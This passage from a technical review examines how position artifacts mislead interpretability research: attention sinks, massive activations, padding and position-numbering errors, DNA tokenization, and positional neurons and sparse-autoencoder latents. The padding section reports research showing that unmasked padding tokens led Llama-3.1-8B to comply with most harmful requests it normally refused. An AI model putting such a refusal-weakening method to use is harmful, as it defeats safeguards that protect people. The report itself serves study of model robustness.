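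Other models cannot be using exactly the same circuit. Many have no query bias, and Ran-Milo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attention sinks formed without feedforward blocks or without any positional encoding.

### What the causal mask does in newer models

Llama adds no position vector at the input, but its causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. Three papers from 2026 start from this fact and differ on how the model uses it.

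Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that the first token stands out because its attention output has higher variance. A later token's output is a weighted average of many value vectors, and averaging reduces variance. If a head gave equal weight to ten independent vectors, the variance of its output would be a tenth of a single vector's. The first token's output involves no averaging, so it keeps its full variance. They confirmed the pattern in Llama-2-7B with random tokens, which rules out typical opening words as the cause.

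They then created a new sink at the eleventh token by stopping it from attending to the ten before it. It also became a sink when they left the attention mask unchanged and exaggerated the difference between its attention output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output vector by the same factor did not create a sink, so a longer vector alone is not the trigger.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, emphasise direction and length. They treat value vectors as having length 1 and sharing a common direction, each at an angle to it with cosine α. If a head gives these vectors weights pᵢ, the expected squared length of its output is

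α² + (1 − α²) · Σ pᵢ²

The first token has only one attention weight, which is 1, so the sum is also 1. Spreading attention over more tokens makes the sum smaller. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the sixty-fifth.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, point out that the first token can attend only to itself, which reduces attention to a fixed matrix multiplication. In Llama and Qwen models, this matrix turns almost any first token towards one "trigger direction". When they tried every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters that the model had hardly seen in training. Few tokens developed massive activations at later positions.

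The mask experiment does not distinguish between these accounts, because a token cut off from its predecessors has high variance, a longer output and the fixed matrix together.

Accounts agree on the next step, in which an early feedforward block strongly amplifies whatever marks out the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe this as squaring, with the output in a massive dimension roughly equal to λ(s · h)², where *h* is the block's input, *s* the trigger direction and λ a very large number. An input that points along *s* produces an enormous output, and most other inputs produce very little. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer. Li, Jiang and colleagues traced the amplification in Llama-2-7B to a few feedforward neurons with unusually large weights. One of them, number 7890, writes mainly to a few dimensions,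 including 2533, one of the two that Sun, Chen and colleagues had found.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of the squaring account. That account assumes that the block's activation function passes its input through almost unchanged, which was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They found that a single entry of the block's input controls whether massive activations appear. In Llama-3.2-1B this is entry 894, which was 8.8 for the first token of a random sequence and between about −0.8 and 1.0 for the other tokens. When they fed the block random numbers, placing the largest in entry 894 produced massive activations, while placing it in other entries did not. Their formula also grows with the square of the input, so the two accounts agree that the block amplifies its input but disagree about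 what triggers the amplification.

Normalisation then turns the massive activations into a nearly constant key. Before each attention block, the model divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. In Llama-2-7B, a typical vector with massive activations has 4,096 entries, two of them 2,557 and −1,507 and the rest around 0.2. Its root mean square is about 46, so division leaves the two large entries at about 55 and −33 and the rest around 0.004. The differences between opening words almost vanish. The first token therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and many heads learn queries that match it.

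Content can still matter in some models. Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token and counted the heads that gave the first position more than 30 per cent of their attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of such heads fell only from 94 to 89 per cent, and from the third layer on it hardly changed. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 87 to 2 per cent. They suggest that because Mistral's attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, the start of a long text kept moving out of the window during training, so the model learned to recognise the BOS token rather than the position. In GPT-2 and Llama, the first token stands out whatever it is, but in Mistral it has to be the BOS token.

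### One without the other

The chain from amplifier to normalisation to sink suggests that a model without massive activations would have no sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of heads that give the first token more than a fixed amount of attention.

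| Design or training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by squashing each entry separately | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Attention output gated separately for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

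Changing the normalisation removed most or nearly all of the activations' extreme size but left the sinks in place. In the last row, activations grew tenfold while most of the sinks disappeared. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets a head's weights sum to less than one, removes the sink but leaves the massive activations.

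Massive activations are one of several ways a model can produce an attention sink, and the mechanism seems to depend on the model's architecture. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Hengyu Li (2026) held the three largest dimensions at zero or at their median value throughout the network. Average attention to the BOS token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, stayed at 0.55 in GPT-2, and rose from 0.64 to 0.71 in Pythia-410m. The contrast is large, though the experiment used only eight texts.

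The GPT-2 result seems hard to reconcile with the circuit described above, because it involves the same three dimensions, 138, 378 and 447. When Ran-Milo and colleagues made the key projection ignore those dimensions, the sink shrank by a third. Normalisation may explain the difference. Removing three huge entries from a vector makes all the others larger once the model rescales it, so weaker traces of position elsewhere in the vector could take their place. Changing the key projection doesn't affect the scale. Nobody has yet compared the two interventions on the same texts.

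### By-product or working part?

Some researchers regard the sink as a side effect of how transformers learn. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training with softmax tends to push attention towards a single token, and that this can lead to sinks and massive activations. The results in the table above also support this view, since models with few sinks or small activations predicted text about as well as the standard one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the overlap between sinks and massive activations incidental.

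However, they think sinks do have a use. When they gave each head a gate, a learned factor computed from the current token that can reduce the head's output, the sinks disappeared. The sinks remained with a fixed gate, which could not respond to the text. This suggests standard models use the first token as a makeshift off switch. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also found weaker sinks and smaller massive activations in a gated Pythia-410M.

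The argument that the first token's prominence serves a function is strongest for models with softmax attention and no gate. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) offers a proof that sinks are necessary for tasks in which the model must respond to a trigger and otherwise do nothing. The proof doesn't cover language as a whole, but many attention heads plausibly have to learn this kind of behavior.

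Sinks may also help to keep tokens distinct, because a head that attends to the first token mixes in little from the rest. McClendon and colleagues describe another proposal, which concerns training. Learning signals accumulate at the first token because so many later tokens attend to it, and a very long vector weakens those signals as they pass back through the normalisation step. They found that the effect depends on the length of the whole vector, and that deleting the largest entry changed the vector's root mean square by only about 5 per cent.

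Peng and colleagues argue that forming a sink early improves a model. They trained models of about a billion parameters and forced the first token to use its own reserved set of dimensions. At one learning rate, the share of sink heads rose from 54 to 71 per cent and average test accuracy from 52.3 to 54.6 per cent. But a gated model in the same comparison scored 54.5 per cent with almost no sinks. The forced sink may well have helped, but similar accuracy was possible without one.

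*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions another explanation, that the model stores information in the first token for later use. The averaging experiment on Llama-2 counts against this for the massive entries, because they worked just as well with the same values in every text. The experiment does not rule out useful information in the token's thousands of other entries.

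An engineer can reasonably treat the sink as optional when designing a new model, but not when studying a model that already has one, because the rest of the network has learned to depend on it.

### How one token distorts an analysis

The most visible effect is on attention maps, grids that show how much each token attends to every other. In GPT-2, the map for "It was the best of times" has a bright first column, as though "It" were the most important word in the sentence. The weight alone is a poor measure of what the head moves, since a large weight on a small value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) illustrates this for a head in BERT by plotting the attention weights, the sizes of the value vectors and the product of the two.

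Deleting the first column and rescaling the rest can exaggerate small attention weights. If a head gives the first token 97 per cent of its attention and "times" 1 per cent, rescaling turns that 1 per cent into 33, so a head that was doing almost nothing appears to attend strongly to "times". The head still shouldn't be dismissed, because Hengyu Li observed that some heads that attend mostly to the first token in ordinary text become active when a passage repeats itself.

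The first token's long vector distorts any calculation that sums squares. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, with the first token's vector 10 units long and the others 1 unit. The squared lengths add up to 199, and the first token contributes 100 of that, or about half. Its vector also points in nearly the same direction in every text, while the other vectors spread over hundreds of directions. The leading component of PCA on such data will very probably separate first tokens from all the others. A researcher who colours the plot by topic or sentiment will then find that the main axis is unrelated to either.

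The first token also distorts averages. In the same example, it adds as much length to the sum as ten ordinary tokens would if they all pointed the same way, which they don't. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes that in models with strong massive activations, the mean vector is concentrated on the massive dimensions. Subtracting that mean from every token, a common first step, then shifts ordinary tokens along dimensions where they had no unusual values.

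The same distortion can affect sparse autoencoders, because researchers usually score them by the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. In the 100-token example, an autoencoder that reproduced the first token perfectly and returned zero for every other token would account for half of the total squared length. Rescaling every vector to the same length before training reduces the first token's influence.

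A reconstruction score that adjusts for vector length can still mislead. In GPT-2, the first token is by far the easiest to reconstruct relative to its length. But in the layers where its vector is very long, replacing the real activations with reconstructions harms the prediction at the first token more than predictions at other tokens. This is probably because later tokens use the massive entries for attention, while the information needed to predict the second word is in the small entries. An error that is tiny compared with the whole vector can therefore be large compared with the small entries.

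Many researchers leave out the first token, as Song and Zhong did. That is enough for GPT-2, but in Llama-2-7B the first full stop or line break also has massive activations, and its position varies from text to text.

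## What do fixed-length windows and padding add?

Researchers partly determine which token comes first. Documents vary in length, but models usually process them in batches, as tables with one text per row and rows of equal length. Software therefore cuts long texts and joins or pads short ones, and each step affects which content appears at which position.

### Cutting and joining texts

The simplest method, truncation, keeps the opening of each document and discards the rest. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B on at most the first 1,024 tokens of each document, with a BOS token in front. Because every window starts where a document starts, titles, greetings and datelines nearly always fall in the first few positions, as in the thousand news articles of the opening example. They also shuffled the activations, because those from the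 same document resemble each other. Shuffling changes only the order of the activations, so one from position 5 still carries whatever information about position it had before.

Averages at late positions are biased toward long documents. Only documents with at least 900 tokens have a token 900, so an average at that position includes novels and court rulings but leaves out most recipes. A unit that responds to legal language could therefore seem more active at later positions.

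Cutting whole documents into consecutive windows weakens the link between early positions and document openings. If a 1,000-token news article becomes ten windows of 100 tokens, only the first window starts with a dateline. A unit that fires on the first 20 tokens of any window fires at the start of all ten, which would show that "news dateline" is the wrong label for it. But the other nine windows may begin mid-sentence, with no earlier text for the model to attend to. One might open with "her resignation on Friday", with nothing before it to identify "her". A unit that responds to pronouns without a known referent would then look like a unit for early positions.

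Packing joins documents, usually with a separator token between them, and cuts the stream at regular intervals. An article can then begin at position 700, where a unit that detects datelines would fire but one that responds only to the first 20 positions would not. This test can't distinguish the two if the software restarts the position numbers at each document and blocks attention across the boundary, because the model then processes each document as if it were in its own window.

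Window length also affects how much the first token counts towards an autoencoder's score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates an autoencoder for Pythia-160M on separate chunks of 128 or 512 tokens and on packed contexts of 2,049 tokens. If the first token's vector is ten times as long as each of the others, it supplies 44 per cent of the total squared length in a 128-token window, 16 per cent in a 512-token window and 5 per cent in a 2,049-token window. The score could therefore change considerably between these formats even if the autoencoder reconstructed the other tokens equally well in all of them.

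### An autoencoder outside its window

An autoencoder trained on short windows can fail on longer ones. GPT-2's input layer allows an unusually complete check. Every vector there is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so researchers can test the autoencoder on every possible pair.

One autoencoder for this layer has 24,576 latents and was trained on texts 128 tokens long, an eighth of GPT-2's 1,024-token limit. One can find its positional latents by averaging each latent's activation over all tokens at each position and scoring the latent by its highest average. Only about 50 latents score highly. Most respond to a range of neighbouring positions, with activation rising to a peak and then falling. Neighbouring position vectors in GPT-2 are so similar that a separate latent for each would add little, and training penalises the autoencoder for using many latents at once.

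Beyond token 128, reconstruction fails so badly that a random vector of similar length would be closer to the original. Positional latents fire again, as though the token were much nearer the start. Latents for particular tokens activate steadily inside the window but become noisy beyond it, and some fire on tokens they did not fire on inside the window. One latent that should respond to arrows such as "->" also fires on "leep" late in a text.

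The formula for a latent shows how this can happen. Before applying its threshold, the autoencoder computes

w · (e + pₜ) + b = w · e + w · pₜ + b

where *e* is the token vector, pₜ is the position vector, and *w* and *b* are the latent's learned weights and bias. Training could adjust *w* and *b* so that the position term did not set off the arrow latent on other words at any of the first 128 positions. It put no such constraint on position 500. If w · pₜ is large there, "leep" can pass the threshold even though it has little in common with an arrow.

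The label "arrow" therefore describes the latent reasonably well only inside the training window. A researcher who collected examples from longer texts might conclude that the latent has several unrelated meanings, but the extra ones appear because the autoencoder wasn't trained on such late positions.

Autoencoders from the same set for GPT-2's deeper layers also fail on 1,024-token web texts. Their reconstruction error and number of active latents stay normal up to token 128 and then rise steeply. Layers 1 to 4 are the worst affected, while the autoencoders for some later layers work until about token 200. GPT-2's layers keep adding position information, so the deeper autoencoders also receive positional signals that were absent from their training data. Two researchers got very different scores for the same GPT-2 autoencoders because one tested them on 128-token texts and the other on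 longer ones.

Autoencoders for Pythia, which uses RoPE, do not seem to have this problem. However, at least some of them were trained on texts of varying length, with the shorter ones padded on the left, so the comparison with GPT-2 involves more than the position encoding. The likely cause in GPT-2 is still the combination of learned position vectors and short training windows.

Reconstruction error also varies with position inside the training window. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, which use RoPE. They measured error at each position in texts of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens. In the middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the error started close to zero and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. It was nearly flat after token 100 for attention outputs and levelled off more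 gradually for the residual stream. For feedforward outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while much of the processing in feedforward blocks involves short phrases. This explanation fits the curves, but they did not test it. Replacing the activations with reconstructions also seemed to harm the model's predictions slightly less at the first few tokens, but those measurements were noisy. Short questions and long documents could therefore differ in error for reasons unrelated to their content. Researchers can avoid this by comparing tokens at the same positions.

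### Padding that the model can see

Padding fills the empty columns in a row with a special pad token. An attention mask marks the columns to ignore, so that real tokens give no weight to pads. Without the right mask, the model treats pads as part of the text. In one widely used software library, this happens if the user leaves out the mask.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) deliberately reproduced the error in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*. They put up to 128 pad tokens in front of prompts and marked the tokens as valid input. They tested ten chat models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters: four from the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 series, two from the first Gemma series, and four from Qwen and Qwen2.5.

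One experiment compared activations on padded and unpadded versions of 128 prompts, using cosine similarity averaged over layers. The similarity fell most in Qwen-1.8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the two Llama 2 models. In Llama 2 and Qwen-1.8B, answer quality dropped sharply with four or more padding tokens. When asked "Are you a human?", Llama-2-7B gave a sensible answer with four padding tokens, an empty one with eight and gibberish with sixteen. The Gemma models were largely unaffected.

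Llama-3.1-8B's activations were more stable, but its behaviour still changed. It refused most of 200 harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5 per cent of them with 128. On a test of social stereotypes, age bias fell as padding increased, while physical appearance bias rose at first, then fell after 16 padding tokens.

The experiment shows what unmasked padding can do, but not how often the mistake occurs or which part of the change causes the effect. The pads give real tokens something meaningless to attend to, and they also replace the first token, which normally serves as the attention sink. A long run of pads may create many sinks, because in the first layer a pad that attends only to identical pads averages identical value vectors, so its attention output is the same as the first pad's.

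Unmasked padding can also distort the "refusal direction", which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. When Himelstein and colleagues computed this direction with and without pads, it shifted in much the same way as the activations. They gave every prompt the same number of pads, but in an ordinary batch shorter prompts get more. If the harmful prompts were shorter on average, part of the refusal direction would reflect the difference in padding.

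In some models, padding has a meaning by design. Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps. *VoidPadding* (2026) describes such models learning to predict the end-of-sequence token both as the end of an answer and as the filler after it. When a model like this fills many positions at once, the end tokens can spread into space the answer needs. Blocking attention to end tokens already in place prevented the spread and let the model produce the correct answer. A unit that responds to padding in such a model may well affect what the model writes.

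### Correct masking, wrong position numbers

Padding can change a text's position numbers even when the mask is correct. Models that generate text usually have their padding on the left, so that the last real token is at the end of the row. If the software takes position numbers from the columns, a text of *L* tokens in a row of width *T* occupies positions T − L to T − 1. A 12-token review gets positions 38 to 49 in a row of 50 columns, but 8 to 19 in a row of 20. In GPT-2, this changes the position vector added to every token.

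In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) measured how padding width affects text classifiers. They masked the pads correctly and compared padding every text to a fixed maximum width with padding only to the length of the longest text in the batch. The table shows how many predicted labels changed.

| Model | Position encoding | Padding side | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
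| GPT-2 | learned vectors | left | 35,591 of 176,778 (20.1%) |
| BERT | learned vectors | right | 0 of 176,778 |
| Qwen3 | RoPE | left | 0 of 29,463 |
| ModernBERT | RoPE | right | 0 of 29,463 |

Right padding leaves the numbers of the real tokens alone, and with RoPE a common shift leaves the distances between them unchanged. The models differ in other ways too, but an intervention on the numbering confirmed the explanation. When Kasa and colleagues numbered real tokens from zero, the padding effect disappeared, and when they restored the column numbers, it returned. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) gives the rule as

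position of token j = max(0, number of real tokens up to and including j − 1)

where the subtraction of 1 applies to the count, so the first real token gets position 0 however many pads precede it.

The correction has to match how the model was trained. When Kasa and colleagues took GPT-2 models that had learned with column numbers and applied the correction only after training, accuracy fell by as much as 9.88 percentage points. In a separate test on 15 fine-tuned GPT-2 models, the correction nearly eliminated label changes, but in five of them this was because the model gave every text the same label.

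Position shifts can affect confident predictions as well, so researchers can't assume that strong responses are safe from padding errors. Among predictions whose top score led the runner-up by at least 4 points before conversion to probabilities, padding changed 51 of 46,006 two-way decisions and 312 of 74,745 decisions with more classes. Switching numerical precision or hardware changed none in 3.65 million comparisons.

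The same mistake could give a probe a false cue. Suppose positive reviews have 20 tokens, negative ones have 80, and the software pads both on the left to 100 columns. If it also numbers positions by column, the first word gets position 80 in a positive review and position 20 in a negative one. A sentiment probe on GPT-2's activations at the first word could then succeed by detecting position. Numbering the real tokens from zero would remove this cue.

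### DNA windows and tokens of six bases

DNA has no spaces or punctuation to show where to divide it. *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning* describes the common practice of dividing genomes into fixed-length windows of about a thousand to a million bases (the letters A, C, G and T). A window edge can split a short sequence that has a biological function. If every window instead starts 1,000 bases before a gene, the gene always begins at the same position in the window, so a unit that responds to position can appear to detect genes.

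This problem also affects sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) used windows of 32,000 bases to train them on activations from HyenaDNA, a model that reads single bases. It then compared the latents with known binding sites for proteins that regulate genes. A match would be more convincing if the latent still activated at the site when the window started elsewhere.

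Tokenization can add a regular pattern of its own. Many DNA models divide the sequence into non-overlapping blocks of *k* bases. When *k* is 6, ACGTGCATTGCA becomes ACGTGC and ATTGCA. If the first A is missing, the first block becomes CGTGCA and every later block starts one base further along. *DNABERT-2* (2023) criticizes non-overlapping blocks for this reason, and *DNATokenizer* (2026) adds that such shifts can split functional sequences.

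These block boundaries repeat every *k* bases, but protein-coding DNA has a real period of three. Cells read it in groups of three bases, called codons, most of which specify an amino acid. The third base can often change without changing the amino acid, so the three positions in a codon have different statistics.

The two periods are easy to confuse when *k* is a multiple of three. *GENERator* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses blocks of six bases, so in an uninterrupted coding stretch each block is two codons long and starts at the same position within a codon. Suppose a researcher changes one base at a time and plots the effect on the model's output, and the first base of each block always has the largest effect. The plot then has a spike every six bases. A frequency analysis of evenly spaced spikes gives equally strong peaks at periods of 6, 3 and 2 bases, and the researcher could mistake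 the peak at 3 for evidence that the model recognises codons. With blocks of five bases, the peaks would be at 5 and 2.5 instead.

Comparisons of model performance show that the choice of tokens matters, but not whether it leaves a periodic pattern in the activations. Wu and colleagues tested blocks of one to eight bases, and six worked best for continuing a DNA sequence. Codon alignment may have helped, but longer blocks also fit more DNA into the same number of tokens. For BERT-type models on a set of 18 classification tasks, *Model Decides How to Tokenize* (2024) reports an average score of 67.65 with non-overlapping blocks of six, 74.35 with overlapping blocks and 75.07 with single bases.

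Overlapping tokens avoid the six-base pattern. In *HGDNA* (2026), each six-base token starts one base after the previous one, so neighbouring tokens share five bases and only four tokens can follow any given token. This overlap could create a different artifact. Neighbouring activations may look alike even for random DNA because their tokens are nearly the same.

The best evidence that a DNA model can learn the codon period comes from *dnaHNet* (2026), in which the model learns where to divide the sequence instead of using fixed blocks. In coding regions of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the model's first stage selected 6.5 per cent of first codon positions as boundaries, 42.6 per cent of second positions and 58.4 per cent of third positions. A pattern that ignored codons would select all three equally often. The overall rate of roughly one boundary for every three bases is weak evidence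 that the model learned codons, because the rate was about the same in other kinds of region.

No published study appears to have separated the token period from the codon period within a single model that uses fixed blocks. Starting the window one base later would help separate them, because a codon signal should stay with the gene while a token pattern moves with the blocks. A three-base shift would be less useful because it would move the three-base part of a token pattern by exactly one cycle, so that part would look the same as before.

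## Which neurons and dictionary features follow position?

Real models have units similar to the imaginary one that fires only on the first 20 tokens. While counting dead neurons, which never fire, in Meta's OPT models, Voita and colleagues found other neurons that fired only at the first few positions, whatever the kind of text. Sparse autoencoders also learn latents (or "dictionary features") that follow position, and in GPT-2 these are among the most active latents.

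### Neurons that fire by position

OPT's feedforward blocks turn negative values into zero, so a neuron either fires or stays at zero. Voita and colleagues ran models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on full inputs of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. For each neuron they calculated the mutual information between firing and position, which measures how much a token's position reveals about whether the neuron fires:

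I = (1/T) · Σₜ [ fₜ log(fₜ / f) + (1 − fₜ) log((1 − fₜ) / (1 − f)) ]

Here *T* is 2,048, fₜ is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position *t*, and *f* is the share of all tokens on which it fires. A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores zero, because fₜ always equals *f*. One that fires throughout the first half of every text and never in the second gets the maximum score, log 2 (0.69 with natural logarithms). Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05.

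The test's results depend on the mixture of texts. On news articles alone, a detector of 20-token datelines scores 0.055, the same as a unit that fires on the first 20 tokens of any text. If only a third of the texts are news, the dateline detector drops to 0.016 and fails the test, while the positional unit still scores 0.055.

The threshold also excludes some units that depend only on position. A neuron that fires only on the first 10 tokens scores just 0.031, because it is inactive almost everywhere and so has little variation for position to explain. Some of the neurons that prompted the search could therefore fall below the threshold.

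Many of the neurons identified as positional oscillate. In the clearest cases, a neuron fires over one stretch of positions, stops over the next and then fires again, regardless of the text. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten such neurons. Their patterns are similar but shifted along the text, so together they cover all positions and none is redundant.

Other neurons switch once, firing at every position before some point and at none after it, or the reverse. Some neurons depend on position in only part of the text. Such a neuron might never fire in the first 500 tokens and then respond partly to content. A researcher who studied it on long documents could correctly identify that content and still be puzzled that the neuron never fires on documents shorter than 500 tokens.

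Oscillating neurons are the most common positional type in OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons that switch fully on and off are replaced by neurons that reach only one extreme. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position. But they tested each neuron separately, so a large model could also spread information about position over many neurons that each score below the threshold.

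Luo and Love found no oscillating similarities among the learned position vectors of the 125-million-parameter OPT model, which has the ten overlapping neurons. The oscillation therefore does not simply copy a wave in the input.

Positional encodings do seem to help models develop oscillating neurons, though. Voita and colleagues trained two small models on web text, one with position vectors and one without. Both developed strong positional neurons, but only the model with position vectors had oscillating ones. This is probably because the other model had to infer position from the causal mask. The mask can supply a signal such as 1/*t*, which falls steadily along the text, and a neuron with a single threshold can use that signal to mark "before token 300" but not several separate bands.

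Training time could also explain the difference. The model with position vectors had no oscillating neurons after 50,000 or 150,000 training batches but had some by 300,000. The other model might have needed even more training to develop them.

In most OPT models, positional neurons come in two groups, one in the first third of the layers and a weaker one in the rest. Voita and colleagues propose, but did not test, that the first group helps detect short word patterns and the second helps the model use longer contexts.

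### The same neurons in separate training runs

Position neurons reappear when researchers retrain a model from a different random seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they got after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

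By this standard, about 4 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 small are universal, and a little over 1 per cent in GPT-2 medium. Using the mutual-information method, Gurnee and colleagues found position neurons among them, mostly in the first three layers. They also found 105 neurons for the BOS token. They had not necessarily expected position neurons, because GPT-2 adds a learned position vector at the input and training could have put the same information in that vector.

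Gurnee and colleagues hypothesized that universal neurons are more likely to be interpretable, and most of the ones they examined did have clear meanings. But a neuron can appear in several models and still be a positional artifact. All five models read the same 512-token windows, so two neurons from different models that fire on the first 20 tokens correlate perfectly. A researcher who wrongly labelled one of them "news dateline" would find its match in the next model and might take this as confirmation.

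It is also unclear how much the position neurons matter to the model's predictions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found that ablating universal neurons significantly affected the small model's predictions. But universal neurons also include detectors of particular words, topics and grammatical forms, so the position neurons may account for little of the effect.

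A neuron can also control how the model uses the first token even if the neuron's own activation doesn't follow position. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues studied neuron 3594 in layer 4, which affects an attention head in the next layer. When they removed the neuron's positive activations from that head's input, the head gave less attention to the first token (BOS) and its output grew. The neuron therefore helps switch the head off. They measured this only in the second half of each input, to avoid the effects of having few earlier tokens. A search for neurons that fire at particular positions could easily miss this one.

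### The busiest latents in GPT-2

Most latents fire rarely, but a minority are dense, meaning they fire on a large share of tokens. Position is a natural candidate for a dense latent to track because every token has a position.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, inspected the densest latents in several autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2. The same two latents were the densest in each autoencoder. One fired more and more towards the end of the input and was active on about 40 per cent of tokens. The other fired more and more towards the beginning, except on the first token, and was active on about 35 per cent. The inputs were only 64 tokens long, and these latents may not work at later positions, like the positional latents that Chughtai and Lau (2024) describe in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*.

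The third densest latent marks the first token, where its activation is nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8, whatever the word. But it is active on about 30 per cent of all tokens, and only 1 in 64 (1.6 per cent) is a first token, so roughly 95 per cent of its activations occur elsewhere. These are much weaker, and Gao and colleagues could see no pattern in them. They suspect interference, meaning that other tokens' vectors happen to overlap slightly with the first-token direction. A random sample of the latent's activations therefore looks like noise, even though the strongest ones clearly mark the first token.

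Position also affects the latents as a group. *Dataset sensitivity in feature matching*, a post on the forum LessWrong, plots the average activation of GPT-2's latents against position. In most layers, the average rises and falls about twice over 1,024 tokens. Setting the position vectors to zero or shuffling them removed the pattern, which suggests that its source is the helix in GPT-2's position table. The post also links the pattern to position neurons, but only as speculation.

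### Distance from the start of a text, paragraph or sentence

Gemma 2 uses RoPE, so it has no position vectors at the input, but autoencoders trained on it also have position latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied the two-billion-parameter version in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using autoencoders from *Gemma Scope*. They counted a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

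They ran the model on 5,000 inputs of 1,024 tokens and measured how far the residual stream pointed along each dense latent's direction at each token. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this number and the token's distance from the start of the input, from the last line break and from the last full stop. This correlation is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 if there is no overall trend. They counted a latent as tracking position if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

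Latents that track distance from the start of the input occur throughout the model, but those that track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph are prominent only before layer 10. The sentence and paragraph groups overlap because full stops and line breaks often occur together.

These latents are only partly positional, because where sentences and paragraphs begin depends on the text. An exact token count would not explain the behavior of two latents in layer 5. One, a paragraph latent, was unaffected by extra line breaks that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues inserted for formatting, which suggests that it follows real paragraph breaks. The other, a sentence latent, fires at the beginnings of sentences, and strongly on topic sentences.

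The 0.4 threshold is loose, since distance accounts for only 16 per cent of the variance in the ranks at that level. But rank correlation measures only steady rises or falls, so the search can miss units that follow position in other ways. For example, a unit that fires on alternate bands of 128 tokens in a 1,024-token input depends entirely on position, yet its correlation with position is only −0.22. The search would have missed many of OPT's oscillating neurons, so it doesn't rule out similar ones in Gemma 2.

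### Are dense latents a fault of the autoencoder?

Some researchers have treated dense latents as a by-product of training and tried to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this view in layer 25, the model's last. They deleted the whole subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents than the original. Deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents had no such effect. The result was the same for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

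This is good evidence that the dense subspace is a property of the model. If the autoencoder training method produced dense latents from any data, the new autoencoder should have learned them again.

The experiment does not establish what each dense latent does, because many sets of directions span the same subspace. Suppose the model represents distance from the start of the text along one direction and distance from the start of the sentence along another. An autoencoder could reconstruct both from two latents that each mix the two distances. Training the autoencoder to use few latents would do little to prevent this, since both directions are active on most tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave more than half of the dense latents unexplained.

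It is also not strong evidence about position in particular. In layer 25, about 40 per cent of the dense latents respond at least partly to directions that have little direct effect on the next-token scores, and about 20 per cent promote or suppress tokens that begin with a certain letter. The sentence and paragraph latents are in much earlier layers. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues plausibly argue that a model needs information about how far it is into a sentence to predict a full stop, but their evidence for the position latents is correlational, because they intervened only on other kinds of dense latent.

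Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues found that the less dense member of a pair always looked uninterpretable, and they suspected a training failure in which one latent cancels unwanted activations in the other. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues instead think that each pair represents a single line. The autoencoder needs one latent for each direction along it because a latent's activation cannot be negative.

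The second view fits a quantity such as position well, though each view could be right about different pairs. If the latent for one end of a line is active early in a text and the latent for the other end is active late, a researcher who names latents one at a time may give them unrelated labels.

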